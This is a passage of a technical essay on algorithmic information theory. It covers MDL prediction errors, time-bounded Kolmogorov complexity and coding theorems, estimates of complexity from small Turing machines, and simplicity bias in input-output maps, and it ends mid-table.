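The mixture's bound is proportional to the complexity of the truth, while the MDL bounds double with each extra bit of complexity. For a 30-bit truth, the mixture's bound is 20.8 and the dynamic MDL bound exceeds a billion.

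In the proof for dynamic MDL, the exponential term comes from rescaling the predictions so that they sum to 1. Let r(x) be the largest value of w(ν)ν(x) for any hypothesis ν. Since r(x) is at least w times the true probability of x, the bits that actually occur contribute at most ln(1/w), as they do for the mixture. But r(x0) and r(x1) can add up to more than r(x), and rescaling them then takes probability away from the correct bit. This excess adds up to at most 1 over all strings, but in the expected error each string's excess is weighted by its true probability divided by r(x), which can be as large as 1/w.

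The bound is nearly attainable. Suppose the true sequence is all ones, and there are 2^20 equally weighted hypotheses. One is true, and each of the others predicts ones before a different step and zeros from that step on. The shortest descriptions of the two possible continuations are equally long, so dynamic MDL gives each continuation a probability of 1/2 until it has ruled out every rival. Its total error is (2^20 − 1)/2, or about 524,000. The mixture's total error is only about 1.3, because just one of the surviving hypotheses predicts a 0 at each step.

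Static MDL can do even worse if we give slightly more weight to the rivals that fail sooner. It then always selects the rival that is about to fail and predicts the wrong bit with certainty more than a million times.

The two methods differ in how much a mistake rules out. Each time the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, it discards at least half of its remaining weight, so it can make at most 20 such mistakes if the true hypothesis is 20 bits long. A predictor that follows one hypothesis may eliminate only that hypothesis when it makes a mistake, and there can be a million others of the same length.

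### When does MDL do about as well?

The worst case requires many rival hypotheses that are about as simple as the true one and make the same predictions for a long time. In an ordinary programming language, the program for "ones forever" is shorter than the program for "ones until step 734,188, then zeros", because the second has to specify the number. Most rivals therefore start with far less weight than the true hypothesis and have little effect on MDL's predictions.

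Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, examine the simplest random sources, which are coins with a fixed bias. Even here the total error can be exponential. In their example, the true coin is fair, and the rivals produce a 1 with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, ever closer to 1/2. With 2^20 equally weighted hypotheses, static MDL has a total error of at least (2^20 − 5)/84, or about 12,500. (This counts only the squared error in the probability of a 1.)

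That figure is less serious than it sounds because the errors accumulate very slowly. The expected error after n tosses is at most about K/n, where K is the complexity of the true bias in bits. If K is 20, the bound after a million tosses is 0.00002, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.0045 in the probability. At that rate, the errors would take at least 10^270 tosses to add up to 12,500. MDL keeps selecting an almost fair coin instead of the fair one, but this hardly affects its predictions. Poland and Hutter consider this behaviour tolerable in practice, unlike the deterministic example, where the error stays large for a million steps.

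The total error also depends more on how the false hypotheses are arranged than on the weight of the true one. It is small in two common cases:

- **Few hypotheses.** With N possible biases, the total error is at most a constant times N + K. This covers a test between two or three hypotheses.
- **Well-spaced hypotheses.** If simple biases are never too close to the true one, the total error is at most a constant times K. Fractions that end after a few binary digits, such as 5/16, satisfy this when the length of a fraction's code is at least its number of digits.

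The constants in the proofs are large, but in simulations with such fractions the total error stayed below half of K. For a truth with a K of 20 bits, half of K is 10, while the mixture's bound on the same measure of error is about 7.

If the complexity of a bias is the length of its shortest program, the result again depends on the machine. A machine can have N-bit programs for the fair coin and for each of the competing biases that cause errors, so the total error grows like 2^N. Poland and Hutter could not determine whether this also happens on machines that people would consider natural.

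### Why select a hypothesis at all?

A mixture often takes too much computation, and even a good approximation can take a lot. Static MDL is the usual choice in practice because it needs only one hypothesis at a time. Poland and Hutter note that many common prediction methods approximate static MDL, since they fit one model with a penalty for complexity and discard the alternatives. The search for the best model is usually approximate too, because it may stop at one that is better than similar models but not the best overall.

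A single hypothesis is also easier to use for purposes other than prediction. Other people can test the claim "This coin lands heads 70 percent of the time" and work out what it implies for a different game. A mixture of a million biases may forecast the next toss better, but it doesn't identify which bias is the true one. If its forecasts go wrong, it may also be hard to tell which assumption caused the error.

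The more weight the discarded hypotheses had, the more dropping them can change the prediction. If the selected hypothesis has 99 percent of the weight given the data, dropping the rest can change the probability of the next bit by at most one percentage point. If it has 2 percent, as it might when many similar hypotheses fit equally well, including the rest could reverse the prediction. Hutter thinks that modest extra assumptions about the source may be enough for 2^(−Km) to predict well, and he does not suggest that it fails on sequences that occur in practice.

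## Do they agree when running time is limited?

By Levin's coding theorem, every probable string has a short program, but that program may take extremely long to run. The program contains a decoder that reruns all programs until it has assigned the right codeword, and no computable function of the codeword's length bounds the time this takes. A string that is easy to generate at random might therefore have no program that is both short and fast.

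Suppose a fast algorithm flips 1,000 coins and turns the results into a string, and 2^900 of the 2^1000 possible sequences of flips produce the string x. The algorithm prints x with probability 2^(−100). One program for x stores one of these 2^900 sequences and runs the algorithm on it. This program is fast but about 1,000 bits long. Another program lists all the strings that are at least as probable as x and picks out x by its position in the list. The position takes only 100 bits to store, but the program may have to run the algorithm on all 2^1000 sequences to make the list. The question is whether x also has a fast program of about 100 bits.

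*Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) described as open the question of whether a string could have enough long, fast programs to make it probable and yet have no short, fast one.

### Adding a time limit

For a string x of n bits, the simplest approach is to ignore every program that runs for more than t(n) steps, where t is usually a polynomial such as n³:

K^t(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x within t(n) steps },

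m^t(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all p with U(p) = x within t(n) steps.

Unlike K and m, the time-limited versions are computable, because we can stop each program after t(n) steps and a program can't read more than t(n) bits in that time. But trying all the programs may take exponential time.

In 1984 Levin proposed a measure without a fixed limit, written Kt with no superscript. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length:

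Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ s : U(p) = x in s steps }.

If a 100-bit program outputs x in 2^30 steps (about a billion), then Kt(x) is at most 130. Doubling the running time raises this bound by 1, as does adding one bit to the program.

Other versions let the program use random bits:

| Measure | Random bits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| K^t | none | at most t(n) steps |
| Kt | none | adds its logarithm to the length |
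| rK^t | private; at least 2/3 of runs must print x | at most t(n) steps |
| rKt | private; at least 2/3 of runs must print x | adds its logarithm to the length |
| pK^t | public; known before anyone chooses the program | at most t(n) steps |

To define pK^t(x), we draw a random string w and look for the shortest program that prints x within t steps when given w. This program can be different for each w, and pK^t(x) is the smallest length that is enough for at least 2/3 of all strings w. A deterministic program is a special case of a randomized program, which is a special case of choosing a program for each w, so pK^t(x) ≤ rK^t(x) ≤ K^t(x).

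Random bits can make a large difference to what we can prove. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of prime numbers. The fastest known way to compute an n-bit prime without random bits takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so some n-bit prime has a Kt of at most about n/2. With random bits, for any fixed ε above zero, infinitely many primes have polynomial-time programs of at most n^ε bits, where n is the prime's length in bits. Each program must print the same prime in at least 2/3 of runs, so it can't just try random numbers until it finds a prime.

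The theorems below are about samplers, algorithms that use random bits to print a string. We'll call a sampler fast if it runs in polynomial time, and write δ for the probability that it prints x. The ideal program length is then log₂(1/δ), or 100 bits in the example. One fast sampler feeds coin flips to U and stops it after t(n) steps, so it prints x with probability m^t(x). A coding theorem for all fast samplers would therefore also limit the gap between the two time-limited measures.

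### A theorem that needs an assumption

Levin showed in 1986 that the problem is easy if we can quickly compute the total probability of all strings that come before x in a fixed order. The interval code for computable distributions then runs in polynomial time. A sampler can generate strings but may not give us a fast way to compute this total.

Antunes and Fortnow handle samplers by choosing a small list of coin-flip sequences that together produce every fairly probable string. In the example, suppose we pick 2^107 of the 2^1000 sequences at random. On average, 128 of them lead to x, and the chance that none does is about 2^(−185). At most 2^100 strings are as probable as x, so a random list almost certainly covers all of them. A program can then produce x by storing the 107-bit list position of a sequence that leads to x and running the sampler once on that sequence.

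The list itself is far too long to include in the program. Antunes and Fortnow replace it with the output of pseudorandom generators, which are fast algorithms that stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks random to some class of tests. The first generator reduces the list to a seed of polynomial length, and the second reduces that seed to a length proportional to log n. This gives

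K^t′(x) ≤ −log₂ m^t(x) + O(log n),

where t′ is another polynomial, possibly much larger than t.

The second generator requires the unproved assumption that some problem solvable in at most 2^n steps has no circuits of size 2^(o(n)). Its circuits would have to grow exponentially even if they had special gates that solve certain hard problems in one step. Lu and Oliveira consider a proof far beyond current techniques and warn that strong assumptions of this kind could be false. Proving an optimal coding theorem for Kt without any assumption would also be a major advance, because it would show that some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast randomised algorithm, which nobody has proved.

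### Paying for the search

In 2021 Lu and Oliveira proved a coding theorem for rKt without any assumption, but with a less precise bound:

rKt(x) ≤ O(log(1/δ)) + O(log n).

The theorem is efficient, meaning that a fast randomised algorithm finds the short program when given x, δ and the sampler. *Optimal Coding Theorems in Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu, Oliveira and Zimand, 2022) reduced the constant factor to 2, apart from smaller terms.

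Their decoder runs the sampler about 1/δ times, or about 2^100 times in the example, and collects the results, which probably include x. The program also contains a fingerprint that picks x out of this list. The fingerprint has to work for almost any list, because whoever writes the program doesn't know which strings the decoder will draw. One older method uses the remainder of x after division by a prime number, and needs about twice as many bits as the logarithm of the list's length. Lu and colleagues halve the number of bits by using a specially designed graph.

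The fingerprint then takes about 100 bits, and the 2^100 runs add another 100 to rKt, for a total of about 200. With the older fingerprint, the total would be about 300. Writing the program is fast, but running it takes time proportional to 1/δ, so no real computer could finish running it for a string with probability 2^(−100).

### Why pseudorandom strings are hard to compress

Cryptographic pseudorandom generators are an obstacle to a better efficient theorem. Suppose a generator G turns a 200-bit seed into 400 bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from random ones. A sampler that picks a random seed and prints G's output gives each possible output a probability of at least 2^(−200). Each output also has a short, fast program consisting of G and a seed that produces it.

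But a fast algorithm that found such programs would break the generator, because we could use it to tell G's outputs from random strings. We could give it any 400-bit string, run the program it returns and check whether it outputs the string. It usually would for G's outputs and almost never would for random strings, since most random strings have no short program at all.

Lu and colleagues use this argument to show that the factor of 2 may be the best possible for an efficient theorem. Suppose an efficient algorithm could give each output of G a program with an rKt of 300. If the 2^200 outputs are all different, most of their programs need about 200 bits, which leaves about 100 for the logarithm of the running time. The test would then take roughly 2^100 steps, far fewer than the 2^200 needed to try every seed. If some generators can't be broken much faster than by trying every seed, no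 efficient theorem can have a factor below 2. Lu and colleagues don't claim that such generators exist, and suggest trying to refute the hypothesis that they do.

Their result doesn't rule out short, fast programs that nobody can find. Under an assumption similar to Antunes and Fortnow's, the same paper shows that rKt(x) is at most log₂(1/δ) + O(log n). So one kind of computational hardness would ensure that short programs exist, while another would prevent us from finding them.

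### Sharing the random bits

For pK^t, Lu and colleagues prove an optimal theorem without any assumption:

pK^t(x) ≤ log₂(1/δ) + O(log T),

where T is the sampler's running time and t is a polynomial in T. The proof follows Antunes and Fortnow's but stops after the first generator. The public random string serves as its seed, so the program doesn't have to include it and the second generator isn't needed.

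The missing factor of 2 matters because doubling a length squares the corresponding probability. With the optimal theorem, Lu and colleagues could also remove the assumption from a result of Antunes and Fortnow about average running times. A problem is solvable in polynomial time on average over every fast sampler's output exactly when, for every polynomial p, some algorithm solves it on each input x within

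2^(O(pK^p(x) − K(x) + log |x|))

steps. Such an algorithm can be very slow only on strings whose shortest description gets much longer when we limit the running time.

However, pK^t is already close to a measure that counts all programs. Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima (2024), in *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, note that for polynomial time limits it is essentially the negative logarithm of a time-limited universal probability. They call it "somewhat artificial" as a measure of compression because the compressor and decompressor must share random bits. They consider rK^t more natural because it uses one fixed program for each string.

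Nobody has proved an optimal theorem for rK^t with a polynomial time limit that covers all fast samplers, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) still lists none. For quantum samplers, *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) proves a theorem with the optimal length for a quantum version of pK^t, but decoding takes about √(1/δ) steps, or 2^50 when δ is 2^(−100). The polynomial-time version is only a conjecture.

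### Existing and being findable

We know more about when a fast algorithm can find the short programs. This depends on whether one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Cryptographic pseudorandom generators, private-key encryption and digital signatures all exist exactly when one-way functions do.

Hirahara and colleagues prove that every fast sampler has a fast method of compression and decompression with nearly optimal average length if and only if one-way functions do not exist. (Here a one-way function only has to be hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths.) If one-way functions exist, some fast sampler produces n-bit strings that have far less than n bits of entropy, yet no fast method can compress them to an average of n − 3 bits. If they don't exist and the time limit is a large enough polynomial, rK^t, pK^t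 and even K are approximately equal for most strings that a fast sampler produces.

*The program is still there* (2026) shows that if one-way functions exist, there are strings of N bits that have fast programs of only about √N bits, but no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding one as short as N/2 bits. For such a string of a million bits, that would mean a program of about 1,000 bits exists, but a fast algorithm would have almost no chance of finding even one of 500,000. The theorem is about large N and doesn't guarantee these particular figures. If P = NP, so that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, a polynomial-time algorithm could find the shortest fast program one bit at a time.

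Even the length of the shortest fast program, K^t, can be hard to compute. Liu and Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard" to compute on average, for any polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n with ε > 0. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) explains that "mildly hard" means that, for some fixed polynomial p, every fast randomised algorithm gets K^t wrong with probability at least 1/p(n) on random n-bit strings, for all large enough n.

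Knowing the length of a string's shortest program doesn't automatically give us the program, as Goldberg and colleagues point out. But Hirahara and colleagues show that for rK^t, finding the length and finding the program are closely linked. If a fast algorithm can usually tell whether a random string has a program below a given length, another fast algorithm can usually find a nearly valid shortest program for the output of any fast sampler.

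### Using the measures on a real computer

A string's compressed length, used as an estimate of its complexity, is an unsafe guide to its probability when the string comes from a fast process that could contain a pseudorandom generator. A million-bit output of a generator with a 1,000-bit seed has a probability of at least 2^(−1000), but an ordinary compressor would leave it at about a million bits. Treating the two measures as interchangeable would then give a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000).

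Lu and colleagues show that if we can only run the sampler and look at its output, directly estimating a probability δ to within a factor of 2 takes a number of runs proportional to 1/δ. For a probability of 2^(−40), that is about a trillion runs.

Even the optimal theorems are less precise than Levin's, because their error terms grow with log n instead of staying constant. For a million-bit string, each log₂ n in the error term allows the probability to differ by another factor of a million.

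A fast compressor is reliable on average for one large class of sources. Hirahara and colleagues show that if a fast algorithm, possibly randomised, can accurately estimate the probability of each next bit from the bits before it, another such algorithm can compress the source's output to within O(log n) bits of its entropy on average. This class includes sources with a known bias, since we can compute their probabilities directly, but not cryptographic generators with a hidden seed.

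## What do measurements on small machines show?

Compressors are little help in estimating the complexity of strings of ten or twenty bits. According to *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, they usually give all strings of up to about 100 bits the same complexity. Jean-Paul Delahaye, Hector Zenil, Fernando Soler-Toscano and Nicolas Gauvrit developed the coding theorem method as an alternative. They run every Turing machine of a given small size, count how often each string appears, and use Levin's coding theorem to take −log₂ of its frequency as an estimate of K.

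An early version, *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), compared the outputs of small Turing machines with those of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change by the same rule. In *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011), Delahaye and Zenil then ran every machine with up to four states, and the group later extended the method to five states.

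### Running every machine

Each machine has n states and uses the symbols 0 and 1. For every combination of a state and a symbol on the tape, it has one instruction. The instruction either writes a symbol and halts, or writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and names the next state. There are 2 instructions of the halting kind and 4n of the other, and a machine has 2n places to fill, so the number of machines is

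(4n + 2)^(2n).

This gives 36 machines with one state, 10,000 with two, 7,529,536 with three, 11,019,960,576 with four and 26,559,922,791,424 with five. Each starts on a blank tape, and its output consists of all the cells it has visited by the time it halts. The frequency of a string s is

D(s) = (machines that halt with output s) / (machines that halt).

To calculate D, we have to know which machines halt. Mathematicians had already settled this for machines with up to four states. The longest run of any four-state machine that eventually halts is 107 steps, so one still running after that will never halt. This maximum is called the Busy Beaver value for machines of that size.

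The corresponding value for five states was unknown at the time, so the researchers stopped each five-state machine after 500 steps. They knew of one that halts only after 47,176,870 steps, so they were certain to miss some outputs. As a check, they ran 12.3 billion randomly chosen machines for up to 5,000 steps. Only 50 halted after step 500, less than 2 in 100 million of the machines that halted. But the rarest strings in the table have frequencies of about 2 in a trillion, so the missing outputs could still affect their measured frequencies. The researchers also fitted an exponential curve to the running times and estimated the missing share at about 6 × 10^(−173), which can't be right because their own sample contained 50 such machines.

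Symmetry and a few simple tests avoided much of the computation. The researchers considered only machines whose first step moves right into a new state, which are 4/11 of the total, and reversed the outputs to account for machines that start to the left. Of these machines, 42 percent had no halting instruction, so the researchers could skip them. Others were in an endless loop. For example, a five-state machine that keeps moving onto new blank cells for more than five steps must repeat a state, and will then continue in the same direction forever. The calculation took 18 days on 25 processors.

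### The most frequent strings

The five-state machines produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits and all but two of those with 12. The longest had 49 bits. The top of the table looks like this:

| Strings | Frequency of each | Estimate of K in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.1750 | 2.51 |
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | 0.0996 | 3.33 |
| 000, 111 | 0.0237 | 5.40 |
| 001, 011, 100, 110 | 0.0229 | 5.45 |
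| 010, 101 | 0.0220 | 5.51 |
| 0000, 1111 | 0.0041 | 7.93 |
| 0001, 0111, 1000, 1110 | 0.0034 | 8.19 |

Strings of one to three bits make up 93 percent of all outputs. Length has by far the largest effect on frequency, and short strings of the same length differ little. For example, the estimates for 000 and 010 are 0.11 bits apart. Zenil's *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* describes an output distribution that was sorted by length, except that 0101010 and 1010101 appeared four places too early.

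For longer strings, the ranking by frequency among strings of the same length mostly agrees with intuition. The most frequent seven-bit strings are 0000000 and 1111111. The alternating strings 0101010 and 1010101 are in the third group, and 1110100 and 0001011 are in the last group.

Psychologists can use tables like these to measure how random a short sequence is. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) released tables for strings with 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 different symbols. For more than two symbols, the researchers ran a random sample of machines instead of all of them.

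### Frequency and program size

A frequency table gives estimates of algorithmic probability, but testing whether frequent strings also have short programs requires a separate measure of program length. In *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) used the number of instructions that a machine carries out at least once. A five-state machine has ten instructions but may halt before using them all. For each string, they recorded the smallest number used by any machine that produced it in a random sample of about 2.8 trillion machines.

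The correlation between the number of instructions and the frequency-based estimate was 0.83, or 0.81 after controlling for string length. For strings of up to five bits, the number of instructions always equals the length, so only the frequency-based estimate distinguishes 00000 from 01100.

Some of this agreement follows from the way the machines are counted. If a machine halts after using k of its ten instructions, the other 10 − k can be anything. Each has 22 possibilities, so 22^(10−k) machines carry out the same computation, and their share of all the machines is

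22^(−k) = 2^(−4.46k).

Counting every machine equally therefore has the same effect as weighting each program by 2^(−length), if a program contains only the instructions its machine uses and each instruction takes 4.46 bits. These programs are prefix-free because a machine that has halted uses no further instructions.

This lets us calculate the gap between the two measures from the published averages. The shortest program has 4.46 bits for each instruction, plus one bit to specify whether the blank tape contains zeros or ones. The frequencies are shares of the machines that halt, so we have to convert them to shares of all machines. Only a machine that halts at its first step can print a single cell, and 1 in 22 machines prints a 1 this way. These machines produce 17.5 percent of the outputs, so about 26 percent of all machines halt within the limit. The conversion adds 1.9 bits to each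 estimate based on frequency.

| Fewest instructions | Average length of the strings | Shortest program in bits | Average −log₂ of probability | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 14.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 23.3 | 13.4 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 36.7 | 28.0 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 17.3 | 45.6 | 39.5 | 6.1 |

The average gap is largest, at about 10.5 bits, for strings that need six instructions. The sample may have missed some shorter programs, which would make the true gaps smaller.

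Much of the gap in the last row comes from an arbitrary choice of the kind Soares had in mind, which is how the states are named. A machine that uses all ten instructions uses all five states, and the four states other than the initial one can be named in 24 ways. This makes the output log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits, simpler by total weight. The rarest strings in the table have a gap of exactly this size, so each comes from a single machine in its 24 versions.

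Soler-Toscano and colleagues also compared frequency with logical depth, Charles Bennett's measure of how long a string's shortest program takes to run. The correlation was 0.41, but it fell to −0.06 after controlling for length. The string 0011110001011 takes only 29 steps to produce, but it needs ten instructions and has the highest estimate in the table, 39.06 bits. The 41-bit string that repeats 10 twenty times and ends with a 1 takes 441 steps but needs only nine instructions, and its estimate is 33.11 bits. The longer string is therefore simpler by both frequency and number of instructions, but the shorter one is simpler by running time.

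The study cites *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) for a comparison with compressors instead of making its own. It reports agreement for strings long enough to compress but short enough to appear in the tables.

### A test with a programming language

Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024) repeated the comparison in *An Additively Optimal Interpreter for Approximating Kolmogorov Prefix Complexity*, using IMP2, a small programming language with variables, arithmetic and loops. Its programs are bit strings, so their lengths can be measured directly. The programs are also prefix-free, and the researchers proved that the complexity IMP2 gives is at most a constant above the lowest possible on any machine of this type.

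The experiment ran all 2.2 trillion programs of up to 40 bits. About 82 percent don't count because they were shorter programs with extra bits at the end that the machine never read. Only 3.8 million programs halted properly, about 1 in 574,000 of all those run. They produced 145 different strings, including every string of up to six bits.

Ranking the strings by frequency gave almost the same order as ranking them by the length of the shortest program found. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.986 overall. String length doesn't fully explain this agreement, because the correlation was still about 0.92 within each string length from three to six bits. Frequency also gave a finer ranking, since strings with equally long shortest programs usually differed in frequency.

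### Machines that are weaker than universal

Do frequent outputs look much the same if the machines can't compute everything? Zenil, Badillo and colleagues (2017), in *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution*, tested several models of increasing power:

- **Finite-state transducers** read an input and write an output, with no memory except their current state. The study ran every combination of a transducer and an input that takes 8 to 22 bits to describe.
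- **Context-free grammars** generate strings by repeatedly replacing symbols according to fixed rules. The study counted how many of 40,000 grammars could generate each string.
- **Time-limited Turing machines** were the four-state machines, stopped after 27, 54 or 81 steps. With a limit of 107 steps, they produce everything that four-state machines can.

The researchers ranked the strings by frequency in each model and compared the result with the ranking from five-state machines. Agreement generally rose with computing power, from transducers to grammars to time-limited Turing machines. The researchers estimate that even the transducers accounted for up to 60 percent of the bias towards simple strings. The one exception to the trend was that the full four-state set agreed less closely than the same machines with shorter time limits. The researchers attribute this to the strings that appear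 early, which are the most frequent and should have the most stable ranks.

The weaker models also missed many of the more random strings. The transducers produced 1,038 of the 8,190 possible strings of up to 12 bits, and the four-state machines produced 1,302, while the five-state machines produced all but two.

The counts differ widely between models. Among transducers with 22-bit descriptions, 0000 is more than three times as frequent as 0. More grammars can generate 000000 than 0, partly because one grammar can generate many strings. On Turing machines, by contrast, 0 is over 40 times as frequent as 0000.

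Two features of the comparison make agreement between the models more likely. The time-limited machines are of the same type as the five-state machines used as the standard, so computing power alone may not explain their similarity. The researchers also gave each string the same frequency as its mirror image and its complement (the string with zeros and ones swapped). They had good reason to do this, but it makes all the models agree that the strings within each such group are equally frequent.

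The study included a standard compressor and Shannon entropy, calculated from the proportions of zeros and ones. The entropy ranking was closest to the transducers' ranking, and the compressor's was closest to the grammars'. Neither matched the five-state ranking as well as the time-limited Turing machines did. The compressor is therefore a poor substitute for the five-state table, but this doesn't show which of the two is closer to K.

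### Putting short blocks together

Larger tables soon become impractical. There are about 95 million billion machines with six states, some 3,600 times as many as with five. To estimate the complexity of a long string, Zenil and his colleagues instead cut it into blocks that are short enough to look up, a technique called the block decomposition method. If block xᵢ appears mᵢ times, the estimate for the whole string X is

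BDM(X) = Σ (estimate for xᵢ + log₂ mᵢ), summed over the different blocks.

For example, suppose a 20-bit string consists of four blocks of 0000 and one of 0001. The table gives 7.93 bits for 0000 and 8.19 for 0001, and repeating 0000 four times adds log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the total is 18.12 bits.

The formula doesn't include the order of the blocks, so its estimate can be far too low. Suppose a string has 1,000 blocks, each chosen by coin toss to be 0000 or 0001. A program for the string has to record the tosses, so K is typically about 1,000 bits. If each of the two patterns appears 500 times, the formula gives about 34 bits.

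The estimate can also be too high, because it counts closely related blocks separately. The blocks 0000 and 1111 add 7.93 bits each, although one is the complement of the other. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that avoids this by reusing code. It counts the full complexity of some blocks and describes the others by how to obtain them from those. To estimate how many bits it takes to turn x into y, it runs small machines on a tape that already contains x and counts how often they print y.

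The new version can also describe one block's program in terms of another's. This helps when similar programs have very different outputs, because comparing only the outputs might not reveal the similarity. The paper's example is a pair of cellular automata, rules 90 and 91, whose rule tables differ in a single bit but which can draw very different patterns.

Sakabe and colleagues prove that their estimate is lower than the old one whenever reuse saves more bits than it takes to record which program belongs to which block. The savings come from information that the blocks or their programs share. But finding the best set of blocks to describe in full is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case, and building a table for every possible starting tape would take far too much computation. The paper therefore outlines how to approximate the new measure.

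The new formula keeps the same term for repetition and still leaves out the order of the blocks. Lowering an estimate improves it only if it was too high. In the example with 1,000 coin tosses, the estimate of 34 bits is already far below K, which is about 1,000, and the new formula could lower it further.

### Is the constant too large?

Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, calls the coding theorem method "only suggestive". He objects mainly to the size of the constant in Levin's theorem. He expects it to be much larger than 100 bits, while he puts the complexities in the experiments at under 20. The five-state table does contain estimates of up to 39 bits, but these are still well below 100.

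Delahaye and Zenil had already replied to this concern. They accept that the constant affects the values, but say it is common to all of them and so should not change their order. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because the constant is only an upper limit on the gap, and the gap can differ from string to string. On the five-state machines, the average gap ranges from 1 bit to about 10.5 bits, depending on how many instructions the strings need.

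Vitányi's argument doesn't show that the real gaps are large, either. For the five-state machines, the average gaps are about a tenth of his figure or less. But these machines are not one universal machine, so we can't infer the constant for any programming language from their gaps.

Vitányi also points out that the reference machine must be more than universal, since a universal machine that requires every program written twice doubles all complexities. Leyva-Acosta and colleagues designed IMP2 to meet this stricter condition.

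### Does every machine deserve the same weight?

Algorithmic probability gives a program the weight 2^(−length), while the coding theorem method counts every machine once. This difference matters less than it seems for Turing machines with the same number of states. Changing a machine's unused instructions doesn't change its output, so computations that use fewer instructions are counted more often, which produces the right weighting.

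IMP2 has no such correction, so a 40-bit program counts as much as a 20-bit one, and IMP2's frequencies are not exactly algorithmic probabilities. A string's frequency should still fall as its complexity rises, because Gács's estimate implies that more complex strings have fewer programs of any given length.

Vitányi objects to the weights in a related paper, which appears to give machine number i the weight 1/i. These weights can't be probabilities because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. This objection doesn't apply to the four- and five-state tables, whose frequencies add up to 1.

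### Does the ranking depend on the machine?

The method's developers argue that most reasonable machines give similar rankings. Their four-state and five-state tables have a Spearman correlation of 0.93 for the 1,832 strings that appear in both, and the two estimates for a string differ by at most about 5 bits. The developers also report similar results for cellular automata and for Post tag systems, which compute by deleting symbols from the front of a string and adding others at the end. Commenting on this work, Chaitin said that short strings had turned out to be less of a problem for the theory than people had feared.

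IMP2 is a harder test because it differs so much from a Turing machine. Its ranking has a correlation of 0.85 with the Turing-machine tables when strings of all lengths are included. Among strings of the same length, the correlation is 0.0 for every length tested, from three to six bits. The overall agreement arises because IMP2 and the Turing machines both usually produce shorter strings more often.

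The correlation is exactly zero because each string's contribution cancels its complement's. The Turing-machine tables give the two strings the same frequency, while IMP2 ranks one as far above the middle as it ranks the other below. IMP2 treats its outputs as numbers, and its frequencies largely follow numerical order, with 000 near the top of the three-bit strings and 111 near the bottom.

The result therefore shows that a choice about how to write the output can determine the whole ranking of strings of the same length, not that the machines' rankings differ at random. Leyva-Acosta and colleagues suggest that IMP2 might need many more programs before its ranking approaches the others, but the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that it ever will for such short strings.

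### What can the tables test?

Frequency tables can't confirm the coding theorem if the theorem is also used to turn their frequencies into estimates of K. Without the theorem, −log₂ D(s) is only a negative log-probability. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* nevertheless presents its results as support for the theory. Even an independent measure of program length could not confirm or refute the theorem from a finite table, because the theorem allows an additive constant, and some constant is always large enough to cover the gaps between program length and −log₂ D(s) for a finite list of strings. Levin proved the theorem, so it doesn't need this support.

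With an independent measure of program length, researchers can use the tables to find how large the gap is on a particular machine, which strings have the largest gaps, and how much of the gap comes from arbitrary choices such as the names of states. The theorem leaves these questions open. To test whether a ranking reflects more than the machine's conventions, researchers can compare different machines on strings of the same length. They could also change one convention at a time, for instance by making IMP2's output method treat zeros and ones alike.

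## Do other random systems and neural networks favour simple outputs?

Many systems have more possible inputs than outputs. An RNA molecule, for example, is a chain of four kinds of building blocks called nucleotides, and it folds into a shape when some of them bond with each other. There are about 10^33 possible chains of 55 nucleotides, but only about 10^13 shapes. If we pick a chain at random, the probability P(x) of getting the shape x is the share of chains that fold into it. P(x) resembles algorithmic probability, with chains instead of programs.

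*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives an upper limit on P(x) from the complexity of x and tests it on RNA and several other systems.

### A weaker coding theorem

Suppose a map f turns strings of n bits into outputs. Given f and n, an algorithm can run f on every input, calculate exactly the probability P(x) that a random input produces each output x, and assign x a codeword of about −log₂ P(x) bits. If f and n are simple, a program needs few extra bits to describe them, so K(x) is at most slightly more than −log₂ P(x). Outputs with high probability must therefore be simple.

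To apply this result, Dingle and colleagues replaced K with an estimate, K̃, based on Lempel–Ziv compression. They counted the distinct patterns that the compressor finds when it reads a string forwards and backwards, averaged the two counts, and multiplied the average by log₂ of the string's length. Their bound is

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on x. They call the resulting pattern "simplicity bias".

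They estimate a by dividing log₂ of the number of outputs by the largest value of K̃. With b = 0, the bound for the most complex output is 1 divided by the number of outputs, which is the average probability of an output. They suggest 0 as the default for b, but usually set it using a sample of outputs.

| System | Input | Output | a | b | Share of outputs that take up half the inputs |
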